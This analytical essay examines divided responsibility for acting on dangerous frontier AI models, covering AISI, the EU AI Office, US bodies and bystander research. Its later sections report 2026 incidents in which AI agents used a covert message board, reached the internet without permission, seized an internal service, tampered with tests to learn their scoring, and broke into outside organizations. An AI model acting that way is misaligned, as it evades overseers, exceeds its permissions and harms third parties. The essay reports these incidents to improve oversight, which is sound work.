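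The ratio based on the $15 million is a better guide to how much the center can do in 2026. The ratio based on the $10 million is more relevant to continuity because it more closely reflects what the center can count on after the loan runs out.

AISI also has more than three times the staff. If it has almost six times the money, it can spend up to about twice as much per person, and part of that could pay for the computing power that testers need. Neither report shows how much of either budget goes to testing, so the difference in testing capacity could be larger or smaller than these ratios suggest.

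### How AISI has influence without legal power

UK AISI can't order a developer to do anything. Its access comes from agreements such as a research partnership with Google DeepMind, which includes shared data and joint publications. The institute also describes memoranda between the British government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, each including commitments to work with it. A developer could presumably stop cooperating without breaking the law.

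Transformer's best evidence that developers take AISI seriously is the developers' own reports on new models. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American center, CAISI, found. But developers choose what goes into these reports, and CAISI may have given them findings in confidence. The reports therefore support the claim that AISI's work reaches developers more strongly than the claim that CAISI's doesn't.

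The institute also has influence within the British government. It contributes to regulation and works with other agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, so a warning from the institute can reach the prime minister without passing through several other offices. Its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

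Such connections can disappear as quickly as the Superalignment team's did at OpenAI. A new prime minister could choose a different adviser or have less interest in AI. The institute would keep its budget and staff, at least at first, but its reports might get less attention.

Transformer argues that even British levels of funding might not give the American center the authority to do its job. Britain's AISI complicates this argument because it apparently gained influence without new legal powers. But AISI had political support as well as money, so its example doesn't show whether money alone would give the American center the same influence.

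Political support seems to matter a great deal in the American case. The center already had respected experts, agreements with developers and, it seems, a chance to test Anthropic's model before the government acted. More money might have helped its staff find more vulnerabilities and earn more credit from developers, but it probably would not have gotten Fall into the meeting with Bessent and Wiles. Having an interim leader doesn't explain the difference between the center and AISI either, because AISI has one too.

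It is unclear whether AISI would keep its influence in a conflict over a valuable release. Many leading developers are American, so Britain has less power over them than the US government does. A careful map would record AISI as a capable owner for finding flaws and mark its ability to stop a release as unknown.

Testing can also create dangers. UK AISI disclosed in an incident report that, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents it was testing took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute deserves credit for noticing and publishing this. But a compiler should also ask whether a testing body can contain the models it tests, because a body that acquires more powerful models will need stronger containment.

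### The EU's AI Office

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents and other information from a developer. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model if that information isn't enough, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

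Article 101 backs these powers with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to the previous financial year, which helps fast-growing companies. If a developer's turnover rose from €5 billion last year to €20 billion this year, the largest possible fine would be €150 million, or 0.75% of its current turnover. That might still be a strong deterrent, particularly if the Commission could also restrict the model, but a company expecting to earn billions from an early release might risk the fine.

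The office sent its first requests for information soon after gaining its new position. Reports differ on whether the requests were dated August 24 or August 29, and on their legal form. August 29 was a Saturday, so it may be the date of a news report rather than of the letters.

The legal form of the requests matters more than their date. A formal request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and set a deadline, and the Commission can fine a developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Act also allows the office to hold a structured dialogue with a developer before making a formal request. A company may cooperate just as fully with an informal letter, but that would show only that the office can ask questions, which AISI can also do. If the requests were formal, they were an early use of powers that the British and American bodies don't have.

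The office's limiting component is probably its supply of specialists. About 145 people work there, but only 36 to 40 of them are in its AI safety unit. Much of the rest of the office works on areas such as legal compliance, innovation policy and support for research. A map that counted all 145 as working on dangerous models would overstate that workforce almost fourfold.

A separate Associated Press report mentioned 38 recruits, and it is unclear whether the figure of 145 includes them. If it includes none of them, the office will have 183 people; if it includes them all, the total stays at 145. The figure of 38 also falls within the range given for the safety unit, so the recruits may include some of the unit's staff. Until the recruits' jobs and start dates are known, it is safer to use 145 than 183.

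Suppose that ten of the safety unit's 40 people work on management, guidance and international meetings, and the other 30 supervise ten developers, with three people assigned to each. Three good specialists can ask hard questions, but they would struggle to test a new model in depth while also reading hundreds of pages of documents and preparing a case that could survive in court. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, which would help if it can find experts who don't depend on the same developers.

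The office resembles the regulator in the earlier example that could ban any model but couldn't interpret a test, though it is in a much better position because it has specialists. It also has legal powers that don't depend on one minister's favor. But the Commission has had those powers for only a few months, so there is little evidence of how it will use them when a large developer resists.

### Whether the Act exempts testing before release

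Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development of AI models before a company places them on the market, but testing in real-world conditions remains covered. The claim in some reports that the Act exempts testing before release is therefore largely correct but easy to misread.

Developers still have to test their models. Article 55 requires the makers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce serious risks. Those risks include ones that arise during development. Under the Act's preamble, developers should evaluate a model particularly before it first goes on the market. Once the model is on sale, the Commission can ask the developer how it tested the model and penalize it for failing to meet its duties.

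Because of the exemption, the office probably can't demand access to an unreleased model while the developer is still testing it, so it depends on the developer's cooperation when a warning could do the most good. It can act against a model already on the market, but by then someone may have used the model to cause harm or stolen a copy. The office's position on access before release is therefore closer to AISI's than its legal powers suggest.

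A model that is never sold is even harder for the office to regulate. The preamble says that a developer's duties should not apply to a model it uses purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra might therefore fall outside the office's authority, depending on how the company uses it.

Lawyers could also disagree about an agent that escapes during a test and reaches real computer systems. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit an accidental escape well. A compiler should therefore mark the office as an owner for models on the European market, but should not assume that it also covers what happens inside a developer's laboratory.

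### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to an earlier Associated Press report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), but it creates no legal obligation.

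The accord makes companies responsible for supervising themselves. Its signatories have plenty of money and expertise, and an auditor with good access could find things that government testers miss. But the companies can limit an outside evaluator's access or stop using its services. The accord has no known budget or staff for enforcement, and by November 8 the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

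The earlier voluntary commitments to the White House, which Wang and colleagues checked, are a discouraging precedent. The new accord may do better, since the companies signed it after a summer of alarming incidents and under much closer public attention. Their published audits would be the best early evidence of whether it does, especially if one reported something embarrassing.

The accord also makes the American center's task less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies are to set up their own evaluations or hire outsiders. The center could perhaps check the auditors' work, but they would have to share their evidence with it, and nothing known about the accord requires them to.

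The White House finalized a separate framework for voluntary testing of frontier models in August but had still not published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In July, Transformer reported that the center was expected to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards then under discussion. The framework may clarify whether this means deciding if a model is ready for release or supplying a report that others may ignore, but a compiler can't tell until outsiders can read it.

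### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force. Its job is to coordinate the government's AI efforts, keep the United States ahead and protect Americans' interests. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. They report to the president and to Wiles.

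This gives the Force far more political authority than the center has. Its leaders can speak directly to the president, and some of them run agencies with powers of their own. But under its charter, the Force must review risks and how people report incidents, and then recommend improvements "under existing authorities". So the Force itself does not appear to have gained any new power over AI companies.

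Its first known product is a report, due within 120 days, on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's proper role. If the period began on October 4, the deadline is February 1, 2027. The president's advisory council on science and technology is also preparing a report on risks. These reports could lead to useful changes, but publishing them doesn't require anyone to test another model.

The Force has no known budget or staff, unlike the Space Force, the military branch on which Trump said he was modeling it. The Force's known leaders all have other jobs, and Clayton has the most. On November 23 a White House official confirmed that Clayton would also be acting national cyber director until the Senate confirmed a permanent one, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*.

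The extra post gives Clayton control of the office that stopped the center's publications, so he may be able to lift that restriction himself. It also leaves him with even less time for the Force. He is a Wall Street lawyer who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, and AFP notes that he has no background in the technology industry. A good manager can lead technical work without having done it, but only with expert staff.

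The Justice Department also claimed a role on November 5, when it announced a task force to coordinate its work on AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will organize criminal and civil cases, recommend priorities and act as the department's contact with the Force. Its members come from the FBI and other bodies. Prosecutors can compel people to comply, so the task force is better placed than the accord to punish misuse. But they usually act after someone has broken the law, and a developer can release a dangerous model without breaking the law.

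Together, the Force and the center might do what neither can do alone. The center could test a model and explain the danger, and the Force could take that explanation to people with the power to act. This would have to happen before the model's release, and the center would have to be free to report an unwelcome result. If the informal reporting to the White House comes to work this way, the center will gain authority even if Congress gives it no new powers. The next decision to delay or approve a frontier model will be a better test of whether this has happened than the Force's report.

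## How many owners can mean that nobody acts

By late November 2026, a compiler could name at least five owners for the requirement "someone in the American government acts when a frontier model looks dangerous". They are the testing center, the Commerce Department above it, the national cyber director, the Super Intelligence Force and the Justice Department's task force. Five owners are safer than one if each would do the job regardless of the others. The danger is that each becomes less ready to act because the others could act instead, which is called diffusion of responsibility.

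### The seizure experiment

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) wanted to explain why 38 people had, according to newspapers, watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping. Later researchers have questioned that account, but their experiment doesn't depend on it.

Each student sat alone in a small room and discussed college life with other students over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One of them mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not ask the other listeners what they were doing. An assistant was waiting down the hall. The experimenters timed how long the student took to leave the room and ended the trial after six minutes if the student had not left.

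Of the 13 students who thought nobody else could hear the seizure, 85% reported it before the victim's voice cut out, about two minutes after he began to speak. The figure was 62% for the 26 who thought one other person was listening, and 31% for the 13 who thought four others were. All the students who thought they were the only listener eventually went for help, but more than a third of those who thought four others were listening never did.

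The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané think these students were still undecided when the experiment ended. Other listeners share the duty to help and the blame for not helping, and any of them might already have gone for the assistant. Yet the students said the others had not affected what they did. So even if an agency sincerely says it would act no matter who else was involved, that is weak evidence that it would.

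From these results, Darley and Latané also calculated the victim's chance of getting help from anyone. If each of n listeners helps with probability P, and they decide separately, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)^n. By the time the voice cut out, this chance was about 85% whether one, two or five people were listening. Extra listeners barely raised it because each was so much less likely to help. Help also came more slowly with more listeners. After 45 seconds, a single listener had helped in about half the cases, while a group of five would not have helped in any.

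The experiment suggests that five owners may be about as effective as one but slower to start, which matters when a release is a week away. It does not show that nobody in a crowd will help the victim.

### Street fights on camera

In many later experiments, people were less likely to help when others were present, according to *The Bystander-Effect*, a review by Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011). But the effect shrinks when the danger is plain. In an earlier experiment led by Fischer, described in the magazine *The Psychologist*, participants saw a man become violent toward a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of those watching alone went to help her, against 6% of those sitting with someone else. When he was large and frightening, the figures were 44% and 40%.

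A dangerous AI model may look more like the small man. The first sign could be a test score slightly above a threshold or an odd line in a log, and a tester who reports it risks raising a false alarm.

*Would I be Helped?*, the largest study of real conflicts, is more encouraging than the intercom study. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 public arguments and fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them. On average, about 16 people were present and nearly four stepped in, for example by pulling an aggressor away or comforting a victim.

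Help was also more likely when more people were there, with each extra bystander multiplying the odds of help by about 1.1. If help came in 80% of conflicts with ten bystanders (odds of four to one), it would come in about 91% of conflicts with twenty.

This is compatible with the seizure experiment, because a large crowd can contain a helper even if each member has become less willing to help. Philpot and colleagues did not measure whether the presence of others made individuals less willing. Their cameras covered city centers with many bars, and they counted even a calming gesture as helping. The correlation with crowd size may also have other causes.

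People in a street can see whether anyone has stepped in, but the students, in separate rooms with headphones, could not. That may explain part of the difference, though the camera study did not test it. Two institutes that share a list of tests in progress resemble the people in the street, while two that keep their work secret from each other are closer to the students.

### The volunteer's dilemma

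Indecision can keep a group from acting, but perfectly calculating owners could also fail to act. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analyzed a game in which one volunteer is enough to provide something that everyone wants.

Suppose N agencies have all seen the same worrying test result, and any one of them could make the developer fix the problem. Each agency gains b if at least one acts. An agency that acts also loses c, perhaps through a quarrel with a powerful company, and c is less than b. The agencies decide at the same time without consulting one another.

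An agency with no partners compares b − c with nothing and acts. With two or more agencies, each would like another to pay the cost, but nobody wants all of them to hold back. If they are identical and have no way to agree on a volunteer, the natural solution is one in which each acts with the same probability and none can do better by changing its own. Game theorists call this the symmetric mixed equilibrium. Its consequences follow in four steps:

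1. An agency that acts gets b − c, whatever the others do.
2. An agency that waits gets b unless all the others wait too. If each waits with probability q, the other N − 1 all wait with probability q^(N−1), so waiting is worth b × (1 − q^(N−1)) on average.
3. If acting were worth more than waiting, every agency would act for certain, and if it were worth less, none would. Neither can last, so the two must be equal, which gives q^(N−1) = c/b.
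4. Each agency therefore waits with probability (c/b)^(1/(N−1)), and all N wait with probability (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

The table shows the formula's results when the burden of acting is 30% of the benefit. Its last column instead shows the results for independent backups, such as pumps that each fail 30% of the time.

| Owners | Chance that each agency acts | Chance that no agency acts | Chance that every backup fails |
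|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 70% | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 26% | 22% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 13% | 26% | 0.0006% |

With two owners, the calculations give the same result, because each agency waits and each pump fails 30% of the time. But five agencies are about 90 times as likely as five pumps to leave the job undone.

The formula treats the agencies' decisions as statistically independent, like the pumps' failures, since no agency knows what the others have chosen. The results differ because each pump's failure rate is assumed to stay at 30% however many pumps there are, whereas an agency's rises from 30% with one partner to 74% with four, as each partner gives it another reason to wait. Anyone who counts five named owners as five backups is assuming that an owner's chance of failing to act doesn't depend on how many other owners there are.

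Higher stakes make it less likely that nobody acts. If the burden of acting is only 10% of the benefit, the chance that all five agencies wait falls from 22% to about 6%. This fits the finding that bystanders are more likely to step in when the danger is obvious.

### What happens when people play the game

Laboratory experiments support only part of this theory. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people volunteer less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But players in several other experiments volunteered more often than the equilibrium implies.

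In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) put participants in groups of two to eight and gave everyone except one unlucky member a $10 bonus. Anyone with a bonus could offer to give up $4, which would leave the donor and the unlucky member with $6 each. Each group needed only one donor, and participants had 30 seconds to decide without learning whether anyone else had volunteered.

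When only one person could help and the donation was anonymous, 40% refused, compared with 55% when seven people could help. If seven people each refuse independently with a probability of 55%, the chance that all of them refuse is about 1.5%. Individuals were less willing to help in the large group, but the unlucky member was far more likely to get the money.

Bergstrom and colleagues estimate that 15% to 36% of participants wanted to be the one who helps, depending on the cost and on whether donors got public credit. A few such people are enough in a large group when the task needs only one volunteer, but not when it needs widespread participation. Steady testing of many models may need several organizations at once.

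A sole owner may also fail to act, as did the 40% who refused when nobody else could help. In Diekmann's game a sole owner always acts, but only because, by assumption, the owner gains more than it loses by acting. If the public gets most of the benefit and the agency bears the burden, the agency may do nothing even when it is the only owner.

Cooperation can also reduce the burden of acting. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), larger groups can be more likely to succeed when the burden on each volunteer falls rapidly as more players volunteer. If two testing institutes published an unwelcome finding together, each might suffer less than if it had published alone, because the developer would find it harder to cut off both. Shared ownership is more promising where owners can plan to act together than where each waits to see if another will go first.

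### Backups that share a weakness

Owners can still fail together even when all of them act. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the American government to put more guards around nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains the warning through three mechanisms. The first is common-mode error, a single fault that disables every component at once. A second engine can keep an aircraft flying when the first stops, but each additional engine can also catch fire, which may destroy the whole aircraft. Similarly, each additional guard could secretly work for terrorists. If each guard has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one traitor is about 5% among five guards and 18% among twenty.

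Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which guards relax because they expect others to stay alert. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. An AI company might shorten its own tests because it knows two outside bodies will examine the model.

AI testers can share a weakness even when all of them are honest, since they often depend on the same developer for access. Suppose that five testers each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, all five miss it 0.24% of the time. Now suppose that in 10% of cases the developer gives nobody the model before release. Each tester can still miss 30% of dangerous models overall, but all five now miss the same one about 10% of the time. Adding a sixth tester would hardly change that figure, while an enforceable right to access the model before release could remove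 most of it.

Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of a guard force to test the three mechanisms. Common-mode error made security eventually decline as the force grew, partly because the model kept supervisory capacity fixed. Shirking wasted effort and made the damage from common-mode error worse. Overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself, but it left the force more vulnerable to one. Because data on real guards are hard to get, these results come only from the simulation, and they show that the argument is coherent under its assumptions.

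Critics of Sagan thought he had overstated the dangers. Bunn points out in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a larger force has enough people for a rule that two must always be present wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. Handlers of nuclear weapons routinely follow such a rule. Additional people make a site safer if someone gives them different jobs, such as watching one another.

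Even a rule that requires two people to check something can fail if each relies on the other. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) describes two fighter pilots who were supposed to independently identify two helicopters. The second pilot could not get a clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly, and they shot down both helicopters, which were American.

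The same thing could happen to a safety review. A company might cite a government institute's tests, while the institute's report relies on the company's results for dangers the institute had no time to examine. A reader would then count two checks on a danger that only one party had examined. A compiler who finds two testers listed beside one requirement should ask which of them ran the test.

### The problem of many hands

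Sharing a task also makes it harder to say who failed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. Many officials contribute to a government decision in different ways, so it can be hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result.

When many people contribute to a failure, Thompson argued for judging each of them by what they contributed and what they knew or could have known. An investigator needs good records to do this. The person at the top is often blamed, but may have known nothing about the failure and had little chance to prevent it. Blaming the whole organization treats the clerk who objected the same as the manager who ignored her.

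Suppose a dangerous model reaches the public after five bodies have handled it. The company's testers noted a problem, its safety committee asked for more data, a government institute ran out of time, an outside auditor checked only whether the company had followed its procedures, and a ministry was waiting for the institute. Each may be telling the truth when it says that its own decision was reasonable and that somebody else had a better chance of stopping the release.

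Expecting such an inquiry can change what the bodies do beforehand. Darley and Latané observed that when a group shares responsibility, the punishment for any one member is often slight or nonexistent. The volunteer's dilemma leaves this out, because its b stays the same however many owners there are. Suppose an agency's only reason to act is to avoid blame, which it weighs at 10, and it weighs the burden of acting at 3. A sole owner acts. If two owners would split the blame equally, each has 5 at stake, and the formula gives a 36% chance that neither acts. With three owners, the chance that nobody acts is 85%. With four, each has 2.5 at stake, which is less than the burden of acting, so none of them acts.

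This is a pessimistic case, because most agencies care about more than avoiding blame. But the danger is predictable for a task that is unpopular to perform and goes unnoticed until it fails.

### From individuals to organizations

All the experiments described here tested individuals, most of whom had seconds or minutes to decide. Government agencies usually have weeks, and their staff can talk to one another. Diekmann found that the volunteer's dilemma has a definite rational answer only if the players can communicate freely, which organizations often can. Their leaders also meet repeatedly, so an agency that always leaves the work to others may get a reputation for it. These differences should make diffusion weaker between organizations than between strangers on an intercom. But an AI agent that escapes during a test, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face, may leave organizations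 very little time to coordinate.

Agencies sometimes fight over tasks instead of leaving them to one another. Some American officials thought that other officials had halted the testing center's publications to gain more say over evaluations. This fits the theory if some tasks bring more credit than trouble. Several agencies may want to publish an assessment of a famous model, while none wants to tell its maker to cancel the launch. A requirement that covers both tasks can therefore appear to have many owners even though nobody wants to do the hardest part.

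Responsibility can also diffuse within a single organization. The former OpenAI employee couldn't tell what the company had promised on safety or who was working on it, yet a map would list the company as one owner. If fifty employees were in that position, each might notice a warning and assume that a colleague had passed it on. A requirement assigned to one organization has a sole owner only if one person there has the job.

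None of this is direct evidence of how often AI safety bodies leave work to one another. To diagnose a particular case, a compiler can ask what each owner would do if all the others withdrew. If an institute would start testing at once, the problem is diffusion of responsibility, and dividing up the work may solve it. If it still couldn't get the model, the problem is access, and all five owners may have the same limiting component.

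### Arrangements that restore action

The simplest remedy is to name one lead owner. Besides the solution in which each agency acts only with some probability, the volunteer's dilemma has stable solutions in which one particular agency acts, the rest stand back, and none would gain by changing. Choosing that agency is hard because each would rather another acted. A government or a written agreement can settle the choice in advance, and the chance that nobody acts then falls from 22% to zero in the example with five owners.

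That zero holds only if the lead is able and willing to do the job. A lead that lacks staff or access 30% of the time leaves the task undone that often, which is worse than the 22%. It therefore works best to name a lead that already has real capacity and keep the other owners as backups.

Under a default duty, the backups know when to step in. For example, the lead institute might have ten working days to report on a new model, after which the job passes automatically to a second institute, which no longer has to guess what the first is doing. If each fails 30% of the time for separate reasons, both fail 9% of the time, and more backups would reduce this further, as they do for pumps. But five institutes taking ten working days each would need ten weeks. Outside evaluators often get one to three weeks before a release, so there may be time for only two institutes.

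The lead may also learn to rely on its backup. If b is 10 and c is 3, a lead that does the work gets 7, while a lead that waits for a dependable backup gets 10. The lead therefore has to face a penalty greater than 3 for missing the deadline, perhaps lost funding or an embarrassing question from a legislature.

A visible record of who has acted could provide some of that pressure, and it would let each owner see whether the work remains to be done. Bergstrom and colleagues tested the effect of public credit by announcing donors' names to everyone in the room. When helping cost $1, the estimated share of people who wanted to be the one to help was 36% with public credit and 22% without it. When helping cost $4, the shares were 19% and 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. Credit may be enough for someone to report a minor flaw, but it seems a weak incentive to confront a major developer.

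The announcement named only people who had helped, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a list of those who hadn't. It also provides little evidence about the value of knowing whether the job is done, because participants never learned this while they could still volunteer.

Ghaffarzadegan describes pluralistic ignorance, in which bystanders conclude that nothing is wrong because nobody else looks concerned. An official who finds no entry for a new model in a shared log could draw the same conclusion. The log should therefore list every release as soon as the developer announces it, with the lead's name, the deadline, and the words "not yet tested" until somebody has tested it.

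## Divided responsibility in the AI incidents of 2026

During 2026, models from at least four AI developers got into outside organizations' computer systems during tests. More than one group of people could have prevented most of these incidents. The published accounts show some of what each group knew and when, so they can help show whether shared ownership, missing capacity or an ordinary mistake caused the incidents. A rival explanation is that these were technical failures that a single owner would also have missed, and it fits some cases much better than others.

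### Three warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Between July 11 and July 13, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and should have had no contact with one another or the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, its staff had seen signs of trouble three times.

| Date | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did |
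|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Apparently did not alert the leaders of incident response |
| June 27 | On-call responders traced a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym test, which were using the message board | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Responders investigating an outage found that an intruder had administrator-level control of a shared internal service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it, and let cybersecurity tests resume on July 7 |

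The rebuild happened to delete the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a side effect and says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI "cleared" the board, which could suggest that the staff understood what it was. By July 8 the agents had a new board and were on the internet again.

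Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Different people were involved in each failure. The team that had seen the message board in May wasn't running the July response, and the leaders of that response, who could have kept the tests off, didn't know about the board. According to WIRED, OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point".

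WIRED asked why the staff who knew had not told Stuckey and other executives. An OpenAI spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, the company could have responded earlier. The team may have assumed that the security staff already knew, which would be diffusion of responsibility. Or it may have taken the messages for the kind of cheating that is common when companies train AI models, or reported them to somebody who did nothing. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of these happened.

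The decision on June 27 is easier to classify. The responders knew about the message board and were handling the alert themselves, and nothing suggests that they were waiting for another team. Their advice to let the test continue was an error of judgment, though an understandable one, because a test that asks agents to attack software will naturally set off security alerts. But eight days later, the leaders dealing with the outage didn't know what these responders had found either.

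### Whether a single owner would have stopped the breach

Good evidence supports the technical explanation. OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem in early July, but the agents then found another flaw that nobody knew about. A single owner might have made the same repairs and been equally surprised.

OpenAI also had software that checks a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI says the version it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident. Still, without such a monitor, a single owner would have had to rely on the same scattered alerts, so this part of the failure was due to a lack of capacity.

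Other technical causes explain why the agents behaved as they did. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for tampering with their surroundings. But these causes don't explain why people let the tests resume on July 7.

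A single owner with all three reports would have had a strong reason to keep the tests off. In six weeks, agents had reached the internet without permission, used a hidden message board, and apparently taken over an internal service. The owner wouldn't have needed to predict the next flaw, because agents can't exploit a flaw when they aren't running. Keeping the tests off would have delayed some results, but that delay seems minor after the third warning.

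Combining the reports would therefore probably have made a different decision by OpenAI more likely, but not certain. The responders in June already had much of the information and let the test continue.

The outside investigation can't settle how responsibility was divided. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored. But OpenAI set the dates to be investigated, June 26 to July 13, which left out the warning in May. The researchers' work also didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes.

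METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers admit they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but they stand by their conclusions. On a requirement map, METR would be a capable owner for "someone outside the company studies what the agents did", but nobody outside the company yet owns "someone establishes which employees should have acted".

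### OpenAI's plan to centralize incident response

OpenAI says the agents' behavior did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident. It plans to centralize its response by setting rules for when staff must report a problem, which teams must take part, and who makes the main decisions, such as pausing a test, isolating a system, notifying people affected, and approving a restart. The plan suggests that in July it was unclear who could make at least some of these decisions.

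If alignment, safety and security staff all have to join every response but no team leads it, each may still expect another to call for a stop. The most useful part of the plan is therefore a new default, under which the people on call are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the test continued because nobody decided to stop it. Under the new rule, the people on call would be expected to pause the test in the face of the same uncertainty, if the alert counted as severe.

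OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert. That would remove the need for a volunteer, but somebody would still have to own the automatic system and check that it covers every test, which the monitoring software did not do in July.

### Tests run with Irregular

Irregular is a startup that tests how well new models can attack computer systems. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reached the internet and compromised outside organizations during Irregular's tests. Google has also confirmed that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during one of these tests.

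ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* overstates Irregular's role by saying that all the incidents revealed by then involved its test environment. The Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's own research environment. OpenAI blames Irregular for a different case. Anyone compiling the incidents who merged these two cases would blame a contractor for a failure inside OpenAI.

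Irregular was involved in all three incidents that Anthropic disclosed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organizations in total. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a "misunderstanding" with Irregular.

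Irregular ran the environment, so it is the obvious owner of the task of keeping the models off the internet. Meta blames a configuration error by Irregular, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, and Irregular accepts in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access was "unintentionally made available". But the developers had turned off some of their models' usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so they were relying heavily on the environment's isolation. Anthropic says that more careful checks of the connection before the tests could have helped, but does not say which company was supposed to make them.

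Both companies could have monitored the runs. Anthropic says that each could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that watching the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, found suspicious runs that day, and had identified all three incidents by the next. It therefore had the transcripts and the skill to interpret them, but it had no reason to look until OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

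This comes closer to diffusion of responsibility than anything known about the Hugging Face breach. Two capable companies could each have checked, and neither did in time. However, Anthropic doesn't say that it was counting on Irregular to watch the runs. Its staff may have believed that the connection was closed and that there was nothing to watch for.

### An ordinary error that lasted for months

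The rival explanation accounts well for how the problem began, since even a company that builds and runs its own tests can leave a connection open. Matt Fredrikson, head of the testing firm Gray Swan, told Semafor that a company could follow every best practice and still find that it needed new ones. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was less forgiving, and described keeping models off the internet as a matter of "basic control measures".

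It accounts less well for how long the problem lasted. Several developers used Irregular's environments, so several security teams had a chance to test the connection. If each took the contractor's word instead, the teams were not independent backups and were open to the common-mode error that Sagan warned about at nuclear sites. Irregular says the cases made public by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had the same underlying cause. A single owner could have made the same mistake in April, but could not have relied on anyone else to find it.

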